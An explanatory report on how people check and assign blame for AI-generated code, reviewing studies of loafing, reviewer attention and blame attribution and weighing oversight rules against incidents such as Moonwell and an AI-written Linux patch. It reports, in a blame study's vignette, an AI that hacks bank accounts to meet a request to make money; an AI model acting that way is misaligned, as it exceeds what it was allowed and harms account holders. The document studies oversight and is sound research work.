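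A related effect is social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they work on a task together. People in groups pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly, as Cymek (2024) recounts in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Loafing is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when both people do the same work. A developer who reviews code after an AI reviewer often works under these conditions, because nobody can see how carefully she checked and the AI's comments have usually been right.

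### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others saw boards on which an industrial robot had supposedly marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed. The researchers had prepared the marks themselves, and these were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80 had no mark.

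Of the five defects the robot missed, students working alone found 4.2 on average, and students checking after the robot found 3.3. The second group therefore missed about twice as many.

The students with the robot didn't seem to be slacking. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the board each student uncovered and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% and took about 11 seconds a picture by the end. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot were looking without fully taking in what they saw. If so, a company could not detect the problem by logging which files a reviewer opened or how long she spent on them.

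Loafing may not be the whole explanation. The students with the robot had gone through 240 pictures without seeing an unmarked defect, while those working alone had found about 19 defects in every 80 pictures. People miss more of what they rarely find, even when they work alone. Airports try to counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans. The experiment cannot separate this effect from loafing, and someone reviewing the work of a reliable coding agent would be exposed to both.

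The evidence is also thin, because the sample was small and the reported statistic would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. The robot still helped overall. If students kept all its correct marks, they and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with about 77 for a student alone.

### Should the second checker see what the first one found?

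Cymek's 2024 experiments paired people with each other instead of with a robot. Participants searched grainy pictures for a letter E that rarely appeared, a task similar to reading mammograms.

In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, and neither loafed. Pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Two inspectors working independently, each finding 40%, should find about 64% between them, slightly less than the pairs found.

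In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks from a supposedly excellent partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each picture, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore have come from first inspectors taking extra care because a colleague would see their marks, rather than from second inspectors loafing. When the marks stopped in the last quarter of the task, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and the pairs still found nearly twice as many.

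Loafing has been more serious in other settings. Cymek describes an experiment in which two people monitored an automated chemical plant together. Each did so much less that the pair checked no more of the system's decisions than one person alone. In another experiment, people proofread a document after someone else had. They spent less time and missed more errors if the earlier reader had been highly reliable, but not if that reader had been careless.

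It is often sensible to check work less carefully after someone else has checked it well, but this becomes dangerous when the earlier check could not find the error that mattered, as at Moonwell.

### Do reviewers treat AI-generated code differently?

Rostedt thought he would have read Levin's kernel patch more closely if he had known an AI wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether reviewers do this. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners, mostly software developers, reviewing four Python files. The researchers labeled certain sections as generated by an AI tool, although people had written all the original code before such tools were common.

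Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading, and 20 of the 32 said they had judged it by the same criteria as the rest. They may have spent some of the extra time on the label itself, which highlighted the code and showed a prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt, for example to check whether the code did what it asked. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them. Rostedt might well have looked for longer, but we can't tell from this experiment whether he would have caught the mistake.

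Other eye-tracking studies have had different results. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, cites evidence that AI-generated code gets less visual attention. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch. That would be a poor strategy for the refund function, because the same agent wrote the code and its tests.

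Working in a group may also change how people check an AI's output. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), students who used language models in their coursework ran tests to verify the output on 59.5% of individual assignments, but on only 20.5% of team assignments. The difference could be due to diffusion of responsibility, or to a division of labour in which one member ran the tests for everybody. The figures are also based on students' own reports.

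Shared responsibility can also motivate people. Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) felt they owed one another good code when colleagues reviewed it. When a language model did the review, they felt answerable mainly to their own standards. A conscientious engineer may work just as well without a colleague's review, but a careless one is no longer under pressure from a colleague's opinion.

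### Judging a decision after it has gone wrong

Anyone who judges a reviewer after a failure knows how things turned out, which the reviewer did not. Knowing the outcome can make it seem more predictable, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result gave the British about a 34% chance of winning. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won, and they said that, given what they had read, the chance of that result had been about 57%. Other groups read that the war had ended differently, and each found its own ending more predictable.

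Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision partly by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with a story about a doctor who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In a 1991 study, 112 anaesthetists judged whether the care in a set of cases had been appropriate. When the researchers changed only a patient's injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of favourable ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Engineers who apply Reason's substitution test to a colleague after an outage also know the outcome and can be biased in the same way, since a price of $1.12 for cbETH looks impossible to overlook once we know the losses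 it caused.

Participants in nearly all the AI experiments below also knew that harm had occurred, so the results can show how people divide blame, but rarely whether anyone deserved it.

### When the colleague is an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Each participant read about two colleagues who processed loan applications together at a lender. For some participants, one of the colleagues was an AI. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but there was no evidence of which one was at fault. Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two colleagues.

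People assigned the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the colleague was an AI than when the colleague was another person. In the study with the smallest difference, participants imagined being the employee. They took 41 points when their colleague was human, leaving most of the responsibility to the colleague. When the colleague was an AI, they took 48, which is close to an even split.

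When participants judged somebody else, the human's share of the blame rose from just over half to nearly two thirds. The split did not depend on whether the mistake was a serious falsification or a filing error. Because the two shares always had to add up to 100, the split doesn't show whether people were equally angry about both.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. Participants thought the human was freer to decide than the AI, and in a statistical model this accounted for a little under half of the effect. The extent to which they believed the AI had a mind did not explain the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their ratings of the human's freedom to fit the blame they had just given. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary how much freedom the employee had. The studies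 were also not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

The averages leave out a lot of disagreement. Most people split the blame fairly evenly between two human colleagues, but their answers varied much more when one of the two was an AI. How an employee is treated after such a mistake may therefore depend heavily on who is judging.

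Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the right answer, since the story contained no evidence against either party. That is debatable, because a participant who thought software cannot be responsible for anything would have had to give all 100 points to the human. There was no slider for a manager, developer or bank.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although years of automated flight had given them little practice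 flying by hand at that altitude.

The lending studies only partly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, which concerns people who have little control over a system. Participants were not told how much control the employee on the loan team had, and they assumed she had more than the AI. A moral crumple zone forms when that assumption is false, for instance when an employee must approve hundreds of applications a day and is not allowed to overrule the model.

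An experiment by Awad and colleagues on cars with both a human and an automated driver provides closer support (cited in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). When both drivers made a mistake, people blamed the automated one less.

### What happens when a developer enters the story

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who asks an AI to make money. The AI does this by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses and how much it deserved blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45.

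These ratings reversed when the user had ordered the hacking: the user got 87 and the AI 47. But it made almost no difference whether the AI only chose how to make money or also decided for itself to seek it. When an AI instead asked a person to make money and the person hacked the banks, the person got 94 and the AI 26. People evidently blamed an AI that chose the crime, but they blamed a human more for the same choice.

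Another version added the AI's developer, who had failed to test the system for security risks. Ratings for the user fell, even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse. Ratings for the AI hardly changed. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI.

The people who read about the developer were about nine years older on average than those who read the original story, and they took part in a later study, so some of the difference in results may come from who took part.

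Carro and Lagnado also found that the user's blame could fall even when no other person was added. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame dropped from 50 to 28. Dividing the AI this way did not reduce the user's blame when the user had ordered the crime.

This suggests a psychological version of the problem of many hands. A long list of contributors may make someone who did nothing obviously wrong look less blameworthy, even though their conduct is the same. People may therefore judge the reviewer less harshly if an investigator describes the incident in twelve steps rather than three.

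### Where blame goes when the AI cannot carry it

An AI cannot pay damages, so a court has to assign fault elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* to see where people would assign it. The 199 American participants acted as mock jurors and each judged two of four accidents, producing 398 records. In one accident, an AI deletes business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

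The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer, which in this experiment meant the company offering the AI system. Of the 190 people who passed the reading checks on both accidents, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

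Three jurors who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript show how differently people did this.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who settled on 55% for the deployer gave it the AI's entire share. The one who settled on 47% raised all three remaining shares in proportion. The one who settled on 30% lowered the deployer's share and raised the victim's and the user's. If the loss was $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would recover $15,000 less under that last verdict than under the first revision.

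How often blame moved to the victim or user depends on what we count. If the deployer should take over the AI's whole share of the blame, this did not happen in 73% of the records that had blamed the AI. If raising everyone's share in proportion is acceptable, extra blame shifted to the victim or user in only 27%. The 73% figure assumes that a company must answer for its AI as an employer does for its staff, a legal view that many jurors may not have held.

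Even the 27% may be too high, because people often give somewhat different percentages when they repeat a judgment. The researchers ignored very small changes, but they told everyone in the experiment that the AI could not bear fault, so no comparison group answered the same question twice without being told this.

Finally, the researchers told jurors about the legal rules for dividing damages and showed them what their percentages meant in money. Under some of these rules, a change of one percentage point could cost the victim all compensation. Jurors rarely moved their percentages across such a threshold, and those who did usually justified it with a new argument about the facts. One juror made what they called "a small adjustment", lowering the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which was just enough to save the compensation.

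### Studies in which machines get more of the blame

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that people blame the human. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people, and then another 317, read about driving mistakes that led to crashes. They blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes, even though they expected the automated cars to make more mistakes, so disappointed expectations do not explain the difference. The researchers thought people might hold machines to a higher standard.

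People may also go easier on someone who delegated to a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 participants solve puzzles that affected another person's pay. Participants could use their own answers or rely on a substitute, which was either another participant or an equally accurate algorithm. The person affected could then raise or cut the participant's pay. When the result was bad, participants who had relied on the algorithm received about 44 cents more than those who had used their own answers. Those who had relied on another person received only about 10 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance. But Feier and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether these two advantages differed, so the evidence that relying on a machine reduces punishment more than relying on a person is weak.

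*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used stories based on real incidents, such as an AI that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. When 180 participants divided responsibility, they gave only about 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmers, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. Participants who thought the AI had something like a mind gave it more, and later experiments confirmed that people blamed an AI more when the story made it seem more human.

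| Study | What happened in the story | How people answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A loan team erred, and nobody knew which member did it | Divided 100 points between the two | The human got more with an AI colleague than with a human one |
| Carro and Lagnado | An AI chose to commit a crime to meet a harmless request | Rated each party separately | The AI got more than the user |
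| Nguyen and colleagues | Four accidents involving an AI, its user and its deployer | Divided 100% among the AI and three other parties | The AI got nothing in three quarters of the records |
| Franklin and colleagues | A driver's mistake caused a crash | Rated only the driver | The automated car got more than a human driver |
| Joo | An AI discriminated or caused other moral harm | Divided 100% among the AI and three human parties | The AI got about 8% |

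Much of the conflict between these results may come from how people had to answer. People who rate each party separately can blame the AI heavily and still blame everyone else. If their ratings have to add up to 100, blaming the AI more leaves less blame for somebody who could have acted differently, and most people then give the AI little if programmers or a company are on the list.

Which parties participants can rate also matters. Someone who can rate only an automated car may blame it out of anger at its manufacturer. Carro and Lagnado's results are some evidence against this, because adding a developer did not lower ratings of the AI. But their participants could blame the developer without lowering their ratings of the AI.

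The stories also differ in how clearly they show who made the harmful choice. The AI that hacked the banks had clearly chosen that method. The loan team story did not describe the AI's role in the mistake, so participants had to rely on their assumptions about AI systems and employees. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same story to several groups and changing only the answer form, the list of parties or the AI's role.

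Incident reports vary in similar ways. When a press statement presents the cause as either "user error" or an AI error, as Amazon's did, readers have two candidates for blame, one of them a person. A postmortem can list several contributors without dividing a fixed amount of blame among them.

### What nobody has tested yet

Most of these blame studies used vignettes, short invented stories that participants read online. Participants' slider ratings had no consequences for them and may differ from how they would treat a colleague they had to keep working with. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that they measured what people said about responsibility, not whether anyone would report an error or accept a sanction.

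The stories also involve far fewer handoffs than real incidents. The longest have three or four parties, and none follows code through a request, a review, a release and its reuse by another team. In most of them, the AI causes harm while it is running, whereas a coding agent may have finished its work months before the code fails. People might then see the code as an ordinary product and think less about the agent's autonomy.

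We can't predict from existing results how much people would blame the reviewer in the refund story. People often blame whoever acted last before the harm, which would shift blame from the reviewer to the team that reused the function. Adding more parties also seems to reduce the blame on each person who did nothing obviously wrong. But the reviewer's job was to catch mistakes, and people might judge someone in that role more harshly than anyone else.

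Research on checking has a similar gap. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue and over-trust in automation. A software company could run such a study by planting faults in its pull requests and randomly hiding the AI reviewer's comments from half the human reviewers. The study would need about 90 planted faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in the circuit-board experiment.

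The company would have to remove every fault before release, and its engineers would need to agree to the study in advance. In 2021, Linux maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed patches without asking.

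## Which rules for assigning oversight fit the cases

Until a company runs such a study, the best test of a rule for assigning oversight is whether it would have helped in the five incidents. The table's Amazon row covers only the March incident, in which an engineer followed advice from an outdated wiki page. The table includes only handoffs that came after the weakness was introduced.

| Incident | Where the weakness entered | Handoffs that followed | Cheapest way to catch it | Who got the blame | What changed |
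|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell | A configuration that left out a price conversion | Three: to reviewers, voters and the live system | Compare every price before and after the upgrade | Claude at first, then the project for testing too little | A vote corrected the feed, and a plan promised repayments |
| Linux patch | An AI-written line that dropped a marking | Two: to the maintainer and into the kernel release | Compare the old line with the new one | Levin, for not mentioning the AI | Maintainers adopted a disclosure rule and later agreed to drop it |
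| react-codeshift | An AI-written skill file | At least one for each copy, in some 237 repositories | Look up the package on npm | Nobody by name | Someone corrected the source, and a researcher registered the name |
| Amazon | A wiki page that nobody had updated | Three: to an AI tool, an engineer and the live shop | Show the page's date beside the advice | The engineer | Amazon updated its internal guidance |
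| Lacey | An outline with unchecked citations | Three: to K&L Gates, back to Ellis George and to the court | Look up the citations | Both law firms | The firms paid $31,100, and Lacey lost her motion |

In four of the five incidents, the person who first passed the artifact on could have caught the fault most easily. The exception is the Amazon incident, where whoever had connected the AI tool to the wiki could have caught it most easily.

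For each rule, we can ask whether it would have given the right person a reason to look in the right place. We can't tell from five failures how often a rule works, because when a rule prevents a failure, there is no incident to study.

### The submitter answers for everything

Under this rule, whoever submits an artifact is responsible for all of it, whatever tool produced it. Everyone then knows whom to ask when it fails, and the submitter usually knows best why it exists.

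Developers seem to accept responsibility for code they produce with an agent. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked 242 people whether a developer who used an agent should be "just as accountable as if they had written the code themselves". Respondents overwhelmingly agreed, including those who did not use agents. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample does not represent developers in general. The question also doesn't specify how accountable developers are for code they write by hand. Colleagues usually review and test that code, so respondents could agree without thinking that the developer should answer for everything.

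In most of the incidents, the rule assigns oversight to a sensible person: Moonwell's contributor, the publisher of the React skill, Levin and Copeland. But they all already had this responsibility in some form, and it did not help them find the fault. Levin, for example, reviewed and tested his patch before signing it. Someone responsible for everything still has to guess where to look, whereas Moonwell's contributor needed only one specific instruction, to print the new prices.

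Submitters may also be handing agents the decisions that would help them know where to look. Ververs and colleagues compared agent users' 2026 answers with the writings of four experienced developers who had adopted coding agents early. In 2025 those four developers decided for themselves which code, documents and logs mattered for a task, and split the work into pieces small enough to review. The 2026 respondents thought people and agents should share both jobs about equally. In the refund story, nobody decided that the bank's documentation mattered, although someone needed to.

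*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineering teams had fully understood it. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. They were presumably estimating, and the article gives no comparable figure for human-written code, which engineers don't always fully understand either. Even if the true figure is half as high, many submitters are responsible for code they could not explain.

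Even someone who fully understands a piece of work can't know everywhere it will be reused. The developer in the refund story could answer for her own bank, but not for one that another team would choose months later.

### A senior engineer signs off

The Financial Times reported that Amazon would require approval from senior engineers for AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, but Amazon denied this. Such a rule is attractive because senior engineers often know which other systems depend on a setting, and a reviewer has no stake in the submitter's solution.

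Seniority did not help much in the incidents where senior people approved the work. Rostedt maintains the kernel's tracing code, and Copeland was the partner leading on the issue. Each relied on a colleague he trusted, and someone more senior might well have done the same.

Sign-off also takes a lot of time. Suppose a department makes 200 AI-assisted changes a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 67 hours. Split among five senior engineers, that is just over 13 hours each, a third of a normal working week. The median developer in the survey by Dorner and colleagues spent three hours a week on review. If the five engineers each spent that long, they would have four and a half minutes per change.

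Surveys suggest that many companies already struggle to review AI-generated code, although most come from firms that sell a remedy. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Its head told Kerner that product managers used to filter out ideas because engineers' time was expensive, and that review is now "the only gate left". CloudBees' *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026) reports that 34% of European IT leaders spend at least an hour reviewing generated code for every hour they save writing it. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, cites team data in which code-review time rose by 441%,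 though this may include time spent waiting for a reviewer.

Companies can save time on code review by letting agents do it. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. If an agent misread the request when it wrote the code, its review may not catch the mistake.

A reviewer's fear of blame can weaken oversight. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months in which WhatsApp engineers used an AI system of the same name and accepted more than 3,000 of its changes. Some reviewers assumed they had no liability and approved changes as if these had no effect, even when the description indicated otherwise. Others assumed they were fully liable for anything a change might later cause. Mao and colleagues concluded that this gave reviewers a reason to avoid complex AI-generated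 changes, especially when the stakes were high and their expertise would have been most useful.

The study gives no counts, so we don't know how many reviewers behaved in either way, but the incentive is easy to understand. A reviewer who approves a difficult change gets little credit if it works and much of the blame if it fails, whereas she risks nothing by leaving it for somebody else. If a company makes senior engineers sign for every AI-assisted change, they may approve the easy ones quickly and leave the difficult ones in a queue.

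### What sorting by risk saves and what gets through

A department could instead ask its senior engineers to read only the riskiest changes. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 changes it makes in ten weeks contain a serious fault, and that a senior engineer catches 70% of such faults when reading properly and 30% when skimming. A quick triage labels a fifth of the changes as risky, and these contain 80 of the 100 faults.

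| What the seniors do | Hours a week, all five together | Serious faults missed in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 200 changes properly | 67 | 30 |
| Skim all 200 | 15 | 70 |
| Read the 40 riskiest | 13 | 44 |
| Read the 40 riskiest and a random fifth of the rest | 24 | 41 |

Seniors with three hours each cannot read every change, so they must choose between skimming all the changes and reading only the risky ones. On these assumptions, skimming misses 26 more faults. Reading everything would catch 14 more faults in ten weeks than reading only the risky changes, but it would take about 53 more hours a week.

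The result depends on how well the department sorts the changes. If it picked the 40 at random, those changes would contain only a fifth of the 100 faults, and the seniors would miss 86. Sorting does better than skimming only if it puts at least 43 of the faults in the risky group.

Reviewing a random sample of the other changes as well takes nearly 11 hours a week and catches only about three more faults. The sample is mainly useful for checking whether the sort works. If seniors find three faults in 320 supposedly safe changes and allow for the ones they miss, they can estimate that about 20 remain among all 1,600.

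Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes that teams sort tasks into four tiers, from an AI that assists a person to one that works alone within limits. The tier depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would cause and how well the AI has done that type of task before. Teams relax their checks slowly, after several rounds without a critical error, but restore them immediately when one appears, and any team member can demand this. For work that a team checks only by sampling, Bara suggests starting with a 20% sample.

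Bara has not tested the framework in practice, but he acknowledges its limits in an invented example. A team samples 15% of the tests an AI has written, and the sampled tests are correct. The team finds a faulty test outside the sample only later, when it combines its work. It then raises the sampling rate to 25%, which would still miss three in four faults.

The sort would have had mixed results in the five incidents. Sorting by size would probably have classed Moonwell's configuration as safe, while sorting by possible harm would have classed it as risky because it set prices for a lender. Levin's patch looked like a harmless clean-up, and it was. Either method would probably have classed the React skill as safe because it looked like documentation. Even where the sort works, the reviewer needs to know what to check. A human reviewed Moonwell's configuration, but nobody looked at the prices.

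### The team that runs the system owns it

Operations staff usually see a failure first and can often stop it, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for whatever they run. At Moonwell, for example, the people watching the live system noticed the wrong price within minutes, after every check before the release had missed it.

Moonwell's team and its risk manager, Anthias Labs, could stop new loans at the false price, but they could not halt the liquidations or quickly correct the feed. A team that owns a system therefore needs the power to switch off parts it did not write. Otherwise it will have to answer for damage it could not stop.

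Other faults never show up in operation. Nobody has reported a slowdown from the missing marking in the kernel. People who ran coding agents could block react-codeshift only on their own machines. In Lacey's case, the closest thing to an operator was the court, which had to act on the brief. Wilner did what this rule requires of operators by looking up some of the cases before relying on them. Few people would say that finding the invented cases was his job.

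The rule also lets earlier teams leave others to deal with the consequences of their shortcuts. A team that saves an hour by skipping a test loses nothing if operations staff then spend ten hours looking for the fault. The leaders in Undo's survey said that their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Stokel-Walker also reports that 93% of them had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis. Undo benefits from high figures for debugging, but the finding about hallucinations still matters for this rule, because the people who run a system may be relying on AI to find out why it broke.

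Some companies have the same team write and run a service, which removes the temptation to leave problems for another team. This arrangement doesn't work for an artifact that comes from a supplier or a public repository.

### An executive answers

CloudBees' *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 46% of 213 technology leaders surveyed held the chief technology officer or the vice president of engineering ultimately accountable for AI-related failures. Only 7% held the developer who shipped the pull request accountable, according to CloudBees' *When AI-generated code breaks production, can you trace who approved it?* (2026). CloudBees sells software that records who approved a release, so it has an interest in making accountability look confused. The margin of error is eight points, so the 46% could be anything from 38%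 to 54%.

These leaders mostly did not name developers, while the developers who answered Ververs and colleagues largely accepted responsibility. The two groups may seem to disagree partly because they were asked different questions. The leaders were choosing who is accountable in their own organisation, while the developers were comparing code from an agent with code written by hand. Accepting responsibility is also easier in a survey, when nothing has gone wrong.

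Executives should answer for decisions that nobody below them can make. Only senior managers at Amazon could drop the goal that 80% of staff use AI tools every week. Hiring reviewers or slowing the agents down also requires someone who controls the budget. In the same survey, 93% of the leaders said their organisations had a set process for checking AI-written code before release, but only 56% enforced it without exception. A junior reviewer who insists on the process the night before a launch needs an executive's backing.

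But an executive cannot check 200 changes a week. If a company holds only the executive accountable, everyone who could have found the fault has a reason to leave the checking to somebody else. The executive may also face few consequences for a failure. In published statements, Amazon attributed its outages to user error, and it has not said that any senior manager was at fault.

Three of the incidents had no suitable executive. Moonwell's token holders governed it by voting, the people who copied the React skill had no common employer, and Linux developers work for many companies. The rule comes closest to fitting Lacey's case, in which the two firms paid and their partners now have a financial reason to make sure somebody checks citations.

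### The tool's provider answers

A provider can fix a fault once for all its customers, for example by making its tool look up every package it names. The provider also sees far more of the model's mistakes than any one customer does, and it could build the cost of failures into its price.

Opinion inside companies may have the same effect. Mao and colleagues observed similar bug rates in AI-generated and human-written code at WhatsApp, but people judged the AI's failures more harshly. They attributed a human error to one person's circumstances but treated an AI error as a failure of the whole approach. The study does not report the bug rates or measure the harshness, so this too is an observation by the people who built the system.

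Judging faults in AI-generated code more harshly than faults in human code is partly reasonable. When one developer misremembers a package name, we learn little about other developers, but Churilov found 104 invented package names that five models all produced. Two sources of code can have the same number of bugs and still differ in how many customers a single bug reaches. The harsher judgment becomes a mistake if a company tightens its checks on AI-generated code and neglects equally faulty human code.

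In most of the incidents, it would be hard to hold the provider responsible. Nobody has established whether Claude wrote Moonwell's faulty line. Copeland used three AI tools and thought he might have miscopied some citations himself, so he might have struggled to say which company was responsible. Amazon both provided Kiro and employed the engineer using it, yet it called the December outage a user error.

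Providers also don't know how customers will use the output. A company that sells a coding agent could make the agent ask whether a bank recognises repeated refund requests, but the company can't find out the answer for every bank. And if customers expected the provider to pay for every failure, some would check less.

### Each handoff has a named owner and a recorded check

A company can divide the duties instead of making one person answer for everything. Each time an artifact passes to someone else, a named person makes a specific check and records it. Each check can then go to someone with the knowledge to make it. For example, Copeland knew that nobody had looked up his cases, and whoever connected Amazon's tool to the wiki could find out how old the pages were.

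WhatsApp's experience gives some support for naming reviewers. Mao and colleagues used AI to replace calls to an unsafe library and sent all these changes to a dedicated team, which accepted 83% of those that people hadn't edited first. Changes for another type of fix went to the owners of the affected code across the organisation, and the acceptance rate was 31%. Many of those changes were ignored until the system abandoned and recreated them.

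This was not a controlled comparison. The fixes involved different languages and different problems, and a change that the system abandoned and recreated could count as a failure more than once. The dedicated team probably did not reach its high acceptance rate by approving everything without reading it. Its members edited 312 of the 632 changes before accepting them, and although they mostly corrected small things such as names and formatting, they had to look at the code to do so.

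Few companies seem to divide duties this clearly. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 14% of respondents said their organisation had well-defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CloudBees suggests that the developer should be able to explain afterwards why she proposed the change, and the reviewer should be able to say what he specifically checked. It also suggests that testers should know what their tests could catch, and release managers should know what shipped and who approved it.

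CloudBees also describes how such a system fails when somebody changes a timeout. The change passes review and testing in its own service but breaks another service that relied on the old value. Everyone did their job, and the fault lay in how their work interacted, as it did in Leveson's chemical reactor. Moonwell could have named an owner for every step and still lost the money if no owner had the task of comparing prices. Somebody therefore has to look at the whole path and identify which conditions the artifact depends on and who would notice if one changed.

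Named owners can also become scapegoats. Bara wants a named person to be accountable for every AI output before it crosses a team boundary, because people have little incentive to keep checking if only a process is accountable. But in the tiers with the least supervision, that person need not read the output and may only confirm that the monitoring worked. If the company then blames them for a fault they had no practical way to find, they become a moral crumple zone. A fair version of the rule holds owners responsible for the check they agreed to make and gives them time to make it.

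Of the six rules, this one fits the incidents best because it is the only one that specifies what to check. But it depends on knowing where the artifact will go next, and the publisher of the React skill could not name an owner at 237 repositories. When people publish artifacts for anyone to copy, the submitter's duty to test them first therefore matters most. An executive still has to give reviewers time, and providers can best make the checks that every customer needs.

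### A three-part test, applied to Moonwell

Dividing duties in advance also makes it easier to decide afterwards who is responsible. Camargo proposes that assigning responsibility to someone requires three things: a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to them, and evidence connecting the two.

Moonwell's contributor meets all three conditions, whether or not Claude wrote the faulty line. They submitted the change, and anyone who submits a price feed to a lender should check which currency it uses. Protos traced the error to the contributor's pull request.

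The human reviewers' job was to examine the change, and they let it through. But the published accounts do not show what Moonwell expected a review to cover. If it asked reviewers only to read the code, they may have done what they agreed to do. The token holders contributed by voting, but it is hard to argue that each of them had a duty to inspect a price feed. Anthropic made the model credited as the commit's co-author, but that credit is too weak to connect the company to the loss.

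Perhaps the most important person is whoever decided which tests an upgrade had to pass. Nobody required a comparison of prices. We don't know who chose the tests, or whether anyone at Moonwell had that job.

This shows that the test is hard to apply when someone's contribution is a failure to act. Thousands of people did not compare Moonwell's prices before the upgrade, but we count this as a contribution only for those who should have done so. We therefore have to establish who had that duty before we can apply the test. If an organisation never gave anyone the job, nobody may be responsible for the omission under the test, except perhaps the people who should have assigned the job.

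Camargo says a team needs to settle who can stop a release, who must question the evidence for accepting it, and who investigates, repairs and explains a failure. For five days after Moonwell's upgrade, nobody could stop it.

### One refund change across three teams

Three teams handled the refund function that paid some customers two or three times. The payments team wrote it with a coding agent, operations staff released and ran it, and another team reused it for bulk refunds through a foreign bank. The shop could have assigned the oversight duties as follows.

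| Stage | Who checks | What they check | What they record | What they can stop or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The payments developer | Whether the bank's test system pays only once when it gets the same request twice | "Safe only with banks that recognise repeated requests", and a link to the agent's session log | She can withdraw the change |
| Review | A colleague in payments | Whether the code still pays once when the bank answers slowly | What he ran, and what he did not check | He can refuse to merge it |
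| Release | An operations engineer | Whether any order gets two refunds while the new code handles 1% of them | The version, the date and who responds to the alarm | She can switch off the retries without asking anyone |
| Reuse | The lead of the bulk-refund team | Whether the foreign bank passes the developer's test | The new team and bank, on the function's list of users | He can postpone the launch |
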